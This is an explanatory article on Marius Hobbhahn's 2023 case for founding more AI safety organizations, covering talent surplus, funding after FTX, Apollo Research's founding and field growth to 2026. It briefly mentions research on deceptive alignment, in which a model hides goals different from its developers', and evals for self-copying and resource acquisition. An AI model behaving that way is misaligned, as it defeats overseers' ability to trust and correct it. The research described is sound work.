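# Marius Hobbhahn's 2023 argument that there should be more AI safety organizations

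## What led Hobbhahn to call for more AI safety organizations?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. On 21 September 2023, Marius Hobbhahn published *There should be more AI safety orgs* on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two sites where many people in the field read and argue. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. Hobbhahn, a machine-learning researcher, had announced a new organization, Apollo Research, less than four months earlier.

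Hobbhahn argued that AI safety organizations could not grow fast enough, so they were turning away many people who could do useful work. He therefore thought founders and funders should start new organizations, even if more than half of them failed, because many of the people involved would otherwise have had no way to contribute.

Hobbhahn used "AI safety organization" mainly to mean a body that employs people full-time, though he also wanted more training programmes. He granted that under normal circumstances it is smarter to join an existing organization than to start one, but his argument depends on the circumstances of 2023 being abnormal.

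### The field in 2023

The AI safety field was small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022, and another 100 on non-technical work such as policy. The technical researchers studied the inner workings of neural networks (interpretability), looked for ways to train and supervise models to do what their developers intend (alignment), and built tests of what models can do or tend to do, especially dangerous abilities and deception (evals).

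OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were building the most capable models, employed safety teams and paid far more than anyone else. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) relied mostly on donations. Universities had a handful of groups, and a commenter on Hobbhahn's essay named ones at MIT, Berkeley, New York University and Cambridge and pointed out that he had said little about them. People without an employer could try independent research on savings or a personal grant, often from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small funder that mostly supported individuals.

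Training programmes prepared newcomers for these jobs. MATS, known in 2023 as SERI MATS, pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who ran the summer 2023 programme, write that it aimed to prepare scholars to work at existing organizations, found new ones or do research on their own. They received 461 applications and accepted 69 people, about 15%. After a month of remote study, 60 of them went on to nearly two months of research, mostly in Berkeley, under 15 mentors. Mentors' time and the programme's budget limited the intake. But one mentor took nobody because they found no application good enough, so the acceptance rate alone does not show that the rejected applicants were ready to do research.

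Funding had become scarcer in the year before Hobbhahn wrote. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had launched a grant-making body, the FTX Future Fund, in February 2022. The fund aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year, according to Howcroft's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned on the 10th. *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Howcroft reported that some researchers at leading universities had lost money they had counted on, and that others were trying to pay grants back before a court could make them.

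The damage went beyond the grantees. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) estimates the loss at several hundred million dollars a year, compared with what effective altruists had expected a year earlier. That figure covers every cause the movement supports, so AI safety's share was smaller. The survey also reports word of mouth from mid-2023 that alignment grantmakers were short of money, after years of being short of good projects to fund. Ajeya Cotra handled technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the field's largest philanthropic funder. She started making grants in the month of the collapse and spent the first few months working full-time on applicants it had affected.

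In a comment on the EA Forum version of Hobbhahn's essay, Thomas Kwa wrote that CAIS had stopped hiring for lack of funds and that FAR AI, another research nonprofit, could add only one research engineer in the coming months. Kwa was repeating what others had said, and he later added that readers should not conclude from it with certainty that money was the bottleneck. Hobbhahn listed the FTX crash first among the possible causes, but said he was guessing.

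### Hobbhahn's job search

Hobbhahn first encountered the AI safety job market as an applicant, an experience he described in November 2023 in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*. In the late summer of 2022, he was partway through a machine-learning PhD at Tübingen and, according to his CV, working part-time for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. He expected to find a position easily because people kept saying that the field needed researchers, and he was a researcher who had read a great deal about AI safety.

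Hobbhahn wrote a plan and asked friends to criticize it. In it, he compared each possible employer with a "default path" of independent research and further study, and ruled out any he liked less than that path, which left five or six. He estimated his chance of an offer at between 5 and 20% for each, and at about 50% for getting at least one. These estimates are consistent, since five or six independent applications with an average chance of 11 to 13% each would give about a 50% chance of at least one offer. He reached the final stage of several application processes but received no offers.

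Hobbhahn estimated that he was about as likely to fail as to succeed, so the result is weak evidence of whether the market was working. He thought every organization had chosen correctly, because the community was small enough that he often knew who had got the job and could see that they suited it better. In one final interview, he could not answer detailed questions about the alignment problem. He knew straight afterwards that he would be rejected, and the experience changed what he worked on.

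He settled on deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing different ones. He wanted to detect this by experiment, at an existing organization if one would take him, and otherwise with a grant or his own money. He says he started Apollo because nobody was working on exactly what he found most important. In the September essay, he argues instead from a shortage of jobs, and says a new organization can do without an original research agenda at first.

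Hobbhahn found colleagues for Apollo through MATS. He was a scholar there in the winter of 2022–23, in a cohort of 58 scholars and 17 mentors, and worked under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Lee Sharkey, who became Apollo's research lead, was a mentor in the same round. MATS's profile *Marius Hobbhahn* quotes him as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explained that founders need to know and trust one another, and that the programme let them watch each other's research for months before anyone had to commit.

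### The founding of Apollo Research

*Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, 2023) introduced the London organization on 30 May 2023. Its staff planned to build evals for deception and also do interpretability research, because they expected sufficiently capable models to be able to fool any test of outward behaviour. They hoped to become outside auditors of the leading companies' models. The announcement named eight starting members: Hobbhahn as director, Chris Akin as chief operating officer, Sharkey, and five others, one of whom later left on good terms.

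Apollo was not yet a legal entity. Rethink Priorities, an established charity, served as its fiscal sponsor, which meant it legally hosted the project and handled its money. The founders planned to leave this arrangement after six to twelve months, but had not decided whether to become an ordinary nonprofit or a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. That would depend on how much philanthropic money they could raise and whether they found something to sell that also made AI safer. Hobbhahn preferred donations or public money because he was wary of what a profit motive might do to an auditor.

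Apollo Research had enough money to start but reported a gap of $1.4 million for its first year. On its website, Apollo Research (2023) estimated that it could make good use of another $4–6 million beyond its existing funds. On 4 June, Hobbhahn raised the figure in the forum announcement to $7–10 million after revising the hiring plan. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June.

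In the same period the founders asked for about $600,000 on Manifund, a funding platform where appointed "regrantors" decide which projects get money. Apollo Research's *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* priced each hire at $150,000 to $250,000 a year, including a London salary, benefits, visa costs and computing. The founders said they had already raised about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from everyone else. That would pay the existing team for roughly a year. They noted that Redwood Research had started with $10 million.

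Hubinger, this time as a regrantor, gave Apollo $100,000 and disclosed that Hobbhahn had been his mentee. He also worried that Apollo might grow too quickly. The founders replied that growing too slowly was the bigger danger, since they had more experiments than people to run them. They added that many talented people in the field could not find jobs. The founders had therefore already made the central claim of the September essay in a request for hiring money, before Apollo had finished its first hiring round.

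### What the essay took from Apollo

Hobbhahn's most direct evidence then came from Apollo Research's hiring round. Apollo advertised that it planned to make two to four offers for its evals team and one to three for interpretability, or seven at most. In September, with the round still open, Hobbhahn wrote that the applications received so far could probably staff a handful of new organizations. He gave no numbers, for confidentiality reasons.

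That is good evidence about the people who applied to Apollo, but much weaker evidence about the field. Job-seekers apply to several places at once, as Hobbhahn had, so five or six organizations can reject the same person. Apollo was also hiring in popular subjects. A third of the final projects at MATS that summer involved evals or demonstrations, and another fifth involved interpretability. Hobbhahn instead inferred that better-known organizations must be rejecting even stronger candidates than a newcomer like Apollo. This may be true of Anthropic, but it is less obviously true of an organization with an unfashionable research programme. His guess that there were 2 to 20 capable people for every place also drew on rejections he had seen elsewhere and on conversations with others who were hiring.

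His view of operations (finance, legal work, recruitment, offices) comes even more clearly from his own experience. Before founding Apollo, he feared that a lack of good operations staff would hold it back, but by September he no longer did. He had found that good people wanted these jobs and that outside organizations would help. But Apollo had a fiscal sponsor from the beginning and a chief operating officer with more than 15 years' experience of growing start-ups, so three junior researchers with a grant might find operations harder than he did.

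The May announcement had also defended Apollo against the charge that it duplicated ARC's existing evals team, which tested models for a broader range of abilities, such as copying themselves and acquiring resources. Hobbhahn answered that a second team would be worth having even if only its members differed, because the two teams would make somewhat different mistakes. In September he went further and said that a new group could spend its first year replicating or extending other people's work. Apollo did not test that idea, because its founders had already agreed on an agenda when they started.

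"This piece is certainly biased!" Hobbhahn wrote, explaining that someone who has just started an AI safety organization believes there was a gap to fill. He did not mention a second problem, which is that he had already secured funding. One commenter, who hoped to start an interpretability company, had applied to several incubators and venture capital funds without success. Apollo Research (2024), looking back on its first year, was also less positive about fundraising than Hobbhahn had been, reporting that it took far more of the leaders' time than they expected. Apollo had grown from 7 to 15 full-time equivalents in about eight months, and new staff were typically ready to contribute within a week or two, which supports what Hobbhahn had said about the quality of applicants. But some of the people Apollo wanted went to industry because it could not make firm offers quickly enough or match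 the pay. There was apparently a surplus of good candidates, but organizations still had to compete for the exceptional ones.

In the November post on the job market, Hobbhahn called hiring in AI safety mostly meritocratic. This is compatible with Hobbhahn's complaint two months earlier about a huge waste of talent, because an employer with five places can rank fifty applicants perfectly and still reject people who would have done good work. After running some 70 to 100 interviews that year, Hobbhahn believed that interviews reveal ability well and that there were far more good applicants than positions. If organizations had been choosing badly, the obvious remedy would have been to improve hiring, and the case for founding new organizations would have been weaker.

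Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, disagreed about the first stage, screening by CV. He commented that it is very noisy, and that a ten-hour work task had shown that many applicants who looked mediocre on paper were good and many who looked good were not. Hobbhahn softened his advice to people who fail at that stage. So some of the waste probably came from poor selection.

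Accurate hiring also poses a problem for the essay's argument. If employers mostly pick the right people, each new organization will tend to recruit less able candidates than the last, and its value depends on how steeply ability declines among those the existing employers reject. Hobbhahn did not measure this in either post. His own career is an encouraging example. Every employer he tried turned him down, rightly in his view, and within a year he was running a funded research organization. But this is a single case, and readers heard about it because it went well.

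## Was talent going to waste, and would failed organizations have cost little?

Hobbhahn's claim, however, was about the whole field. The argument of *There should be more AI safety orgs* runs as follows:

1. Employers and training programmes reject many people who could do useful AI safety work.
2. Independent research suits only a few of these people.
3. Existing organizations will not grow fast enough to employ the rest in the time available.
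4. A new organization that fails costs little.
5. Founders and funders should therefore start more organizations.

Hobbhahn advised people who already worked at an AI safety organization to stay there in nearly all cases. The exception was someone whose research agenda (a connected set of questions and methods) could occupy many more people than their employer would allow. He also suggested starting with a trial, in which two to five people work together for half a year and then either form an organization or disband. That makes the fourth step more plausible, since a short trial wastes far less than an organization that struggles for years.

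### How many capable people had no place?

Hobbhahn guessed that there were 2 to 20 capable people per place. The low figure is for people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting work, and the high figure is for people who could do so within half a year, given decent mentoring. The number therefore depends on how much training employers will provide, and Hobbhahn thought AI safety employers provided too little. He wrote that companies in most industries accept that new staff contribute little for the first couple of months.

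Hobbhahn had no solid method for the estimate and hoped someone would do it properly. Besides Apollo's applicants, he had seen MATS and two Redwood Research courses, MLAB and REMIX, reject people he thought could contribute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood and ARC had rejected people he thought somebody should clearly hire. He also knew of MATS graduates who could not find full-time work, and of machine-learning engineers who wanted to join the field but saw no opening.

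Some of the people who replied to the essay fit this description. Nathan Helm-Burger, a data scientist who had led a team, had spent a year and a half on independent alignment research, with some help from the LTFF. Many organizations had turned down Helm-Burger, who was starting to find a part-time commercial job attractive just for the colleagues. Helm-Burger later added that the post had led to a good position. Two other commenters worked outside the field and said they would move into it if they could find a way.

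A proper estimate would count each applicant once, however many places rejected them. It would also need a common test of ability, since Hobbhahn relied on his own judgement of who "could contribute", and some follow-up of rejected applicants to see who did good work when they got the chance. Removing duplicates would lower the ratio, but including people who never applied, many of whom he believed worked at technology companies, would raise it.

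One commenter asked why some AI safety jobs paid so well if so many people could do them. Competition for exceptional candidates, which Apollo also faced, may explain the high pay. But the pay also suggests that employers did not see the people they rejected as close substitutes for those they hired.

Hobbhahn had heard a stronger version of this objection, that a few researchers produce most of the value and already have jobs. He replied that it is hard to predict who those researchers will be and that even the best do more with a team. He added that a very unequal spread of talent is no reason to stop growing the field at the 100 to 500 people it then had rather than at 10,000. His point about prediction is in some tension with his view, two months later, that interviews reveal ability well, though ability at interview is different from eventual impact. He is right about the cutoff, but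 that doesn't show that the next person is worth a salary and a mentor's time.

Rejected applicants could work alone on a grant, which Hobbhahn called a temporary solution for a small subset of people. Those with families or established careers rarely accept the risk, and in his experience, which was only anecdotal, women liked it less than men did. He also thought most people were more productive in a team. Helm-Burger, who had a grant and plenty of ideas, complained mainly of having nobody to work with.

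### How fast would the field have to grow?

Hobbhahn based his argument that existing organizations were too slow on a calculation he called fairly speculative. He assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full-time on alignment, and that solving it might be as hard as the Manhattan Project, which involved 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which involved 400,000. On those figures, the field would have to grow by a factor of between 260 and 4,000. He rounded this to 1,000, or three tenfold increases.

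Hobbhahn first used Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI, about 2040. That left roughly five years for each tenfold step, or growth by a factor of 1.6 a year. But he expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, and three steps in ten years would mean doubling every year. He also wanted the first two steps within three to five years, so that people had time to build expertise and start research that takes longer to produce results. He therefore settled on tenfold growth every two years, or a factor of about 3.2 a year. He thought a handful of existing organizations could grow the field tenfold in four years, but probably not in two.

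The comparison with the Manhattan Project and Apollo is weak support for Hobbhahn's argument. Most people on the Manhattan Project built or ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and most of Apollo's workforce belonged to the contractors that manufactured its equipment. These projects could use so many people because scientists and engineers had worked out roughly what to build. AI safety researchers in 2023 had no design that 100,000 people could carry out.

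The target is also far larger than the surplus of talent Hobbhahn described. Even if all 100 to 500 existing jobs count as places, 20 capable people for each gives a pool of 2,000 to 10,000. Employing all of them would complete little more than the first of the three steps.

Actual growth was much slower. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in the field in 2022 and about 1,100 in September 2025, which is growth of roughly 40% a year. Non-technical work grew fivefold, while technical research only doubled, to about 600. McAleese's fitted curve for technical staff since 2010 rises by 21% a year, and at that pace tenfold growth takes 12 years.

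Critics of the count said that it covered people at self-described AI safety organizations and missed many academics and Chinese groups. One critic put the technical staff of a Berkeley centre at 18, where McAleese had 10. But a count that is too low by the same proportion every year still gives the right growth rate. The count could have missed growth of 3.2 times a year only if the undercount had grown enormously.

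New organizations did supply much of the growth. In McAleese's table of technical groups, the 30 that started in 2023 or later had about 240 FTEs in 2025, about 40% of the total. Five of these groups accounted for about 60% of those jobs: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), METR, Goodfire, Apollo and Transluce. Half of the 30 had three people or fewer. Not all 240 jobs came from new founders, since AISI is a government body and METR grew out of ARC's evals team.

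Applications for AI safety training grew faster than the field. Ryan Kidd of MATS reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications to the programme were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications from would-be mentors by 2.2, but "deployed research talent" by only 1.25. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher doubles about every two years. More applications do not necessarily mean a larger number of capable applicants, and Kidd acknowledged that being a founder gave him a conflict of interest. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would require it to grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 a year.

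| Path | Growth per year | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's preferred pace | 3.2 times | 2 |
| What he thought existing organizations could manage | 1.8 times | 4 |
| Three tenfold steps by about 2040 | 1.6 times | 5 |
| Whole field, 2022–2025 (McAleese) | 1.4 times | 7 |
| Deployed research talent (Kidd) | 1.25 times | 10 |
| Technical staff, long-run trend (McAleese) | 1.21 times | 12 |

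Even with the new organizations, the field grew more slowly than Hobbhahn thought it could with the existing organizations alone. He may have overestimated how fast the existing organizations could grow, which would strengthen his case for new ones. Or a shortage of something else, such as money or experienced supervisors, may have limited both new and existing organizations, and founding more would not by itself have fixed that shortage.

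Hobbhahn also proposed a simpler benchmark, that organizations should hire at least half of all MATS scholars immediately after the programme. He wrote in 2023 that the field was not even close. Kidd said in late 2025 that placements had consistently improved, which is encouraging but does not show that half of a cohort leaves with a job. More talent could also be going to waste despite better placement, because MATS was by then choosing its scholars from many more applicants.

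### Who bears the cost of a failure?

Opportunity cost is what the same people and money would have achieved if nobody had started the organization. Hobbhahn argued that it is close to zero for people with no other way into AI safety, and may even be negative, since some of them would otherwise take jobs making AI more capable. If the organization closes, its staff keep what they have learned and can apply for jobs elsewhere.

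This argument is persuasive for junior staff but less so for founders. Hobbhahn suspected that few people could both run an organization and direct its research, and people with both skills usually have good alternatives. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, one of the organizations discussed below. If such a person spends two years on something that fails, the field or a university loses two years of an experienced researcher's work.

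New organizations also use other people's time. Anyone in Hobbhahn's larger group needs a mentor, and tenfold growth in two years would mean nine newcomers for every person already in the field. He answered that many fairly junior people would already make good mentors. Later recruitment gives this some support. MATS had 87 prospective mentors for its winter 2025 programme, who asked for a total of 223 scholars, though these figures don't show how many would have mentored well. Grantmakers' time was scarce too, and Cotra commented on the essay that new organizations, especially those with inexperienced founders, often brought complications that other grants did not.

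Hobbhahn suggested a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, for groups of up to five. Ten five-person groups that failed after a year would cost $5 million to $15 million. Established nonprofits were struggling to pay for new staff that year, so the money could have been used elsewhere.

Some people worried that new organizations would keep talented people from joining the safety teams at the leading AI companies, which needed them. Hobbhahn replied that staff were free to leave, and that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had so much more money, status and computing power that they could probably hire anyone they wanted. That answers the worry about the companies, but nonprofits without those advantages also compete with one another for senior people. The founders of Resolution, a large nonprofit that started in 2026, acknowledge that a shortage of experienced researchers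 for founding teams limits how much money funders can put to use, and that their own recruitment may worsen the shortage.

### What became of the groups that people started?

Hobbhahn named two research agendas, both from fairly junior people, that he would have given at least $500,000 for a year. One was Jesse Hoogland's work on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that relates what a neural network learns to the geometry of its possible settings. That work led to Timaeus, which Hoogland and colleagues had begun planning in June 2023, three months before the essay.

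Timaeus had 8 full-time-equivalent staff in McAleese's 2025 count. By spring 2026 it had a team of about 20, according to its hiring notice, with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. But it could not always offer secure jobs, and in January 2026 it was recruiting researchers on hourly contracts that depended on grants of six months to a year.

In June 2026 its leaders joined researchers from AISI to launch Sequent, which they soon renamed Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described Sequent as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and has the money to pay them, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Hobbhahn's confidence in a junior researcher with a promising idea looks well placed.

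But Resolution's founders also argue against relying on small organizations. They write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies train their largest models, and that the engineering this requires is hard for small groups to afford. They also want researchers from different areas to work in the same building, because separate organizations that exchange ideas every six months would do so very few times before superintelligence arrived. Timaeus was evidently good at developing an idea, but its leaders concluded that they needed a much larger organization to apply it.

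The other agenda was Kaarel Hänni's work on discovering latent knowledge, which means using a model's internal activity to find out what it represents as true. Hänni was research lead at Cadenza Labs, a group of four MATS alumni whose LTFF grant ran out at the end of September 2023, days after the essay appeared. They asked for enough money to continue for three or six months and received a small part of it. They reported on Manifund that the money covered two people's stay at a shared office in Berkeley and some computing and conference costs. The group produced a workshop paper on improving methods for discovering latent knowledge and mentored students.

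Cadenza was still operating in summer 2026, when it led a lie-detection contest with a $50,000 prize pool, in partnership with Northeastern University and Schmidt Sciences. The organizers' page, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), lists four Cadenza researchers, three of them doctoral students, but not Hänni. Other researchers have used the group's work. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses datasets from *Liars' Bench*, a set of tests for lie detectors by two Cadenza researchers.

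Hänni has meanwhile worked on how neural networks compute with more features than they have neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls a paper by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni groundbreaking. Cadenza therefore cost funders little and did useful research, but it has created few of the full-time jobs that Hobbhahn wanted new organizations to provide.

Catalyze Impact tried to create more AI safety organizations. Its founders believed, as Hobbhahn did, that the field had too few, and they planned an incubator to help people find co-founders, advice and funders. Their proposal, Manifund's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program*, set a criterion for success that at least 30% of the organizations each raise more than $1 million within a year.

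Eleven organizations took part in the pilot in London in the winter of 2024/25. Catalyze Impact listed a single founder for seven of them, although the programme was partly meant to help founders find a co-founder. Ten of the organizations said how much money they wanted, and only TamperSec, which makes tamper-detecting enclosures for AI hardware, wanted more than $1 million. The fundraising test therefore looked unattainable from the start.

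Their plans varied widely. More Light wanted to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and Netholabs was recording mouse brains to emulate them. Most of the eleven were unlikely to hire many of the machine-learning researchers whom MATS and Anthropic had rejected.

At least two of the eleven were still operating later in 2025. McAleese counted one full-time-equivalent employee at Luthien, which builds tools to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and Kidd named TamperSec among security start-ups with venture capital. The other nine do not appear in McAleese's tables, but the tables omit many small groups, so their absence is not evidence that they closed.

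The same gap makes it hard to test how much is lost when an organization fails. McAleese records only three closures among technical groups, and all three groups were founded before Hobbhahn's essay. Someone who compiles a list from the web in 2025 will easily miss a group that formed in 2023 and disbanded six months later. Its members may have moved to better jobs, as Hobbhahn expected, or left the field.

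### Do shorter timelines weaken the case?

In 2023 some people wanted funders to save most of their money until shortly before very powerful AI arrived. Hobbhahn replied that experiments on existing models, such as those in evals and interpretability, already produced useful feedback. Even a funder who knew which year would be the last, and planned to spend more than half the budget in it, would need trained people to fund.

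This reply assumes that people do the research. In April 2025 Hobbhahn himself published a post titled *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. Some of the Catalyze Impact founders had the same goal. Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research expected AI to be able to do most current engineering and research work within six months. Jacques Thibodeau was building a company and predicted that more than 99% of its employees would be AIs.

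Mehta's forecast was too early, but the direction was right. By spring 2026, Timaeus was using AI assistants to work through theoretical calculations, run experiments and write code. According to its hiring notice, the main bottleneck was checking and supervising the assistants' work, so Timaeus particularly wanted people who had supervised graduate students or managed research. Kidd likewise wrote that AI was increasingly replacing or supplementing "Iterators", the researchers who mainly run and refine experiments.

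These changes affect the two ends of Hobbhahn's 2 to 20 estimate differently. Someone who can already judge research may now accomplish much more, with AI doing the routine work, while someone who needs half a year of mentoring is a riskier hire. Six months of training plus a year spent replicating other people's results, which Hobbhahn suggested a new organization could do first, adds up to 18 months. That is 15% of the available time if transformative AI is ten years away, and half of it if transformative AI is three years away.

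The founders of Resolution, who think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, do not currently plan to recruit people who need substantial mentoring. They admit that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. They expect most of their impact to come from automation, which requires a lot of computing power. A funder can buy computing power much faster than it can train a thousand researchers. The case for spending money now is therefore stronger than it was in 2023, although there is less reason to spend it on paying beginners.

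If automated research proved hard to check, people would remain the main constraint, and the field would need more people with research judgement. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time, because AI systems make mistakes, and mistakes that depend on research judgement can be very hard to catch. They say humans acquire that judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring. A beginner hired in 2023 could have had three years of both by now.

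## Could existing organizations and funders have done the job instead?

Even if capable people were underused in 2023, existing organizations might have been better placed to employ them. Ben West, commenting on the EA Forum version of *There should be more AI safety orgs*, guessed that most people who can found an organization could also be middle or senior managers at an existing one, and would probably achieve more there.

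### Growing what already existed

Hobbhahn replied that this depended on three things:

- **How much managing the person would get to do.** Existing organizations were hiring so slowly that a manager was unlikely to build a team as quickly as a founder could.
- **Whether any existing organization wanted the work.** Someone with a very different research agenda might have nowhere to use their management skills.
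- **How large the field had to become.** If a handful of organizations with 100 to 500 people in total could solve the problem, joining one was probably better.

West questioned the point about hiring speed. The standard assumption is that an organization's percentage growth does not depend on its size. At 10% annual growth, an organization with a hundred staff adds ten people in a year and one with ten staff adds one. West knew of no evidence that small companies generally add more people than large ones, and understood there to be substantial evidence for the opposite. Hobbhahn did not reply in the thread.

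West's arithmetic is right, but it does not show where a potential founder should work. Ten organizations of ten people, each growing by 10%, also add ten people between them, so on this assumption the field grows equally fast however its staff are divided. The better choice depends on whether one more manager would make the large organization grow faster. If a lack of money is limiting its hiring, the new manager may run a team that someone else would have run.

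Young organizations can also grow much faster than 10% a year. Apollo added eight full-time equivalents in about eight months, while a hundred-person organization growing at 10% a year would need almost ten months to add as many. But Apollo was one of the successes, and many new groups stayed tiny.

Magdalena Wache once agreed with West. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *There should be more AI safety orgs*, she wrote that she used to think new organizations were not useful, because existing ones already had management, operations and more colleagues to work with. She changed her mind after asking people at several of them why they did not hire more, and learning that growing was much harder than she had assumed. A larger organization takes more managing and is slower to change direction, and its overhead does not necessarily shrink much. Its projects also share a reputation, so one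 team's mistake can hurt the others.

Hobbhahn's view of operations supports her. If an existing organization's main advantage is its finance, legal and recruitment staff, that advantage is small when a founder can easily find such people. He thought earlier effective altruist organizations had struggled to recruit operations staff largely because they made the job unattractive, sometimes describing it as whatever nobody else wanted to do. He also thought a handful of people trying out an idea for six months would not need much operations support.

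A commenter called Denis, who was trying to move into the field, proposed a way for existing organizations to grow faster. An organization of 100 people that wanted to reach 200 within a year would first keep the right staff on its most critical work. It would then assign about 20 others, most of them fairly senior, to work full-time on expansion for a few years. They would begin by recruiting 10 to 20 experienced people. Each recruit would have a mentor and be ready to mentor others after three to six months. The new part would stay partly separate until the leaders were confident that a merger would work. Denis argued that the newcomers would benefit from the organization's name and contacts, which a start-up might need years to acquire.

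This would avoid some of the problems Wache described, but a fifth of the staff would stop doing most of their normal work, and the plan depends on hiring experienced people, who were scarcer than junior applicants. Few AI safety nonprofits in 2023 could have spared 20 people. Another commenter wanted new groups to operate as subordinate units of the main organizations, which would handle their administration, but whose leaders would still control what the groups worked on.

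Neither proposal helps people who live far from any AI safety organization and cannot move, as Shay Ben Moshe pointed out in reply to West.

Universities were another option for the rejected applicants. One commenter noted that about 60,000 researchers had attended AI conferences in 2022 and that three-quarters of AI publications came from the education sector. If safety research came to resemble the rest of AI, universities would do much of it. But the commenter conceded that perhaps only professors could start a new academic group, so this route offered little to a software engineer whom Anthropic had turned down. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, AI companies and nonprofits also do a growing share of safety research, and the nonprofits have more resources than universities and can move faster.

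### What would funders pay for in 2023?

Hobbhahn wanted funders to announce a "starter package" for new groups, with a fast application process. He described two versions. The one already mentioned, $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, had to cover computing, food, an office and equipment as well as salaries. The other would give five people a total of $250,000 to $500,000 for six months, which is $100,000 to $200,000 per person at an annual rate. The six-month version would commit the funder to much less, at most $500,000 for a group of five, compared with $1.5 million for the year-long version.

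Hobbhahn suspected that funders and founders were in a "stand-off", with funders waiting for good proposals and potential founders hesitating to write them because they saw that money had become scarce. A visible offer of funding would help end it. He was also puzzled that large funders told him AI safety was their biggest priority when almost everyone else he spoke to found money tight.

Ajeya Cotra's reply for Open Philanthropy largely explains this. She confirmed that AI safety was a top priority and that the organization wanted to spend more on it, but she was the only person there who focused mainly on technical research grants. She had no team yet and expected one person to join in October. She had deliberately not opened a general call for applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. Another commenter, Tom Barnes, was surprised that a funder that had granted over $300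 million on AI risk had so few people making these grants.

Cotra also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's career development, PhD or postdoc. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund new organizations, as its grant to Apollo that June had shown, but it had no settled policy and had to think through each case from scratch, so even a proposal that came to nothing took time that Cotra could have spent on other grants.

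Linch, a fund manager at the LTFF, surveyed the other funders in a comment and found little additional funding for new organizations. The LTFF lacked money and a clear strategy. Linch expected that even if the LTFF doubled its fundraising, it would support its existing grantees and more independent researchers before most new organizations, though Hobbhahn regarded independent research as a stopgap. Linch knew less about the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but thought it had trouble hiring good grantmakers and was unsure how much its funder would give. Other institutions mostly followed Open Philanthropy's lead, chose obviously safe projects or saved their money.

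Thomas Kwa cited the hiring troubles at CAIS and FAR AI as a sign that money was short, and added that fewer than half of the current MATS scholars had received funding for independent research. Vaidehi Agarwalla replied that an organization's inability to hire does not by itself show that funding is too low, because one must first show that the organization does enough good to deserve more money. She also doubted that independent research suited most junior people, so she thought it might be right that some scholars went unfunded. Kwa answered that CAIS and FAR AI had each produced several impressive papers, but he later softened his claim because of uncertainty about their impact.

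### The money by late 2026

Funding has since grown substantially. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

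Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders. Many of the figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
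| SFF | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| **Total** | **about 570** | **about 1,850** |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because Manifund adds up the public grant lists of two whole funds, which cover more than those three kinds of work. Linch thought in 2023 that individuals from outside effective altruism might eventually provide the largest share of the money. That has not happened yet, since Coefficient Giving still provides more than half of the total, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

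Much more money may follow. After Anthropic's record share offering, KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, though not all of that will go to AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it is increasing its own funding partly because it expects large new donations like these, and organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums. Its other main reason is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

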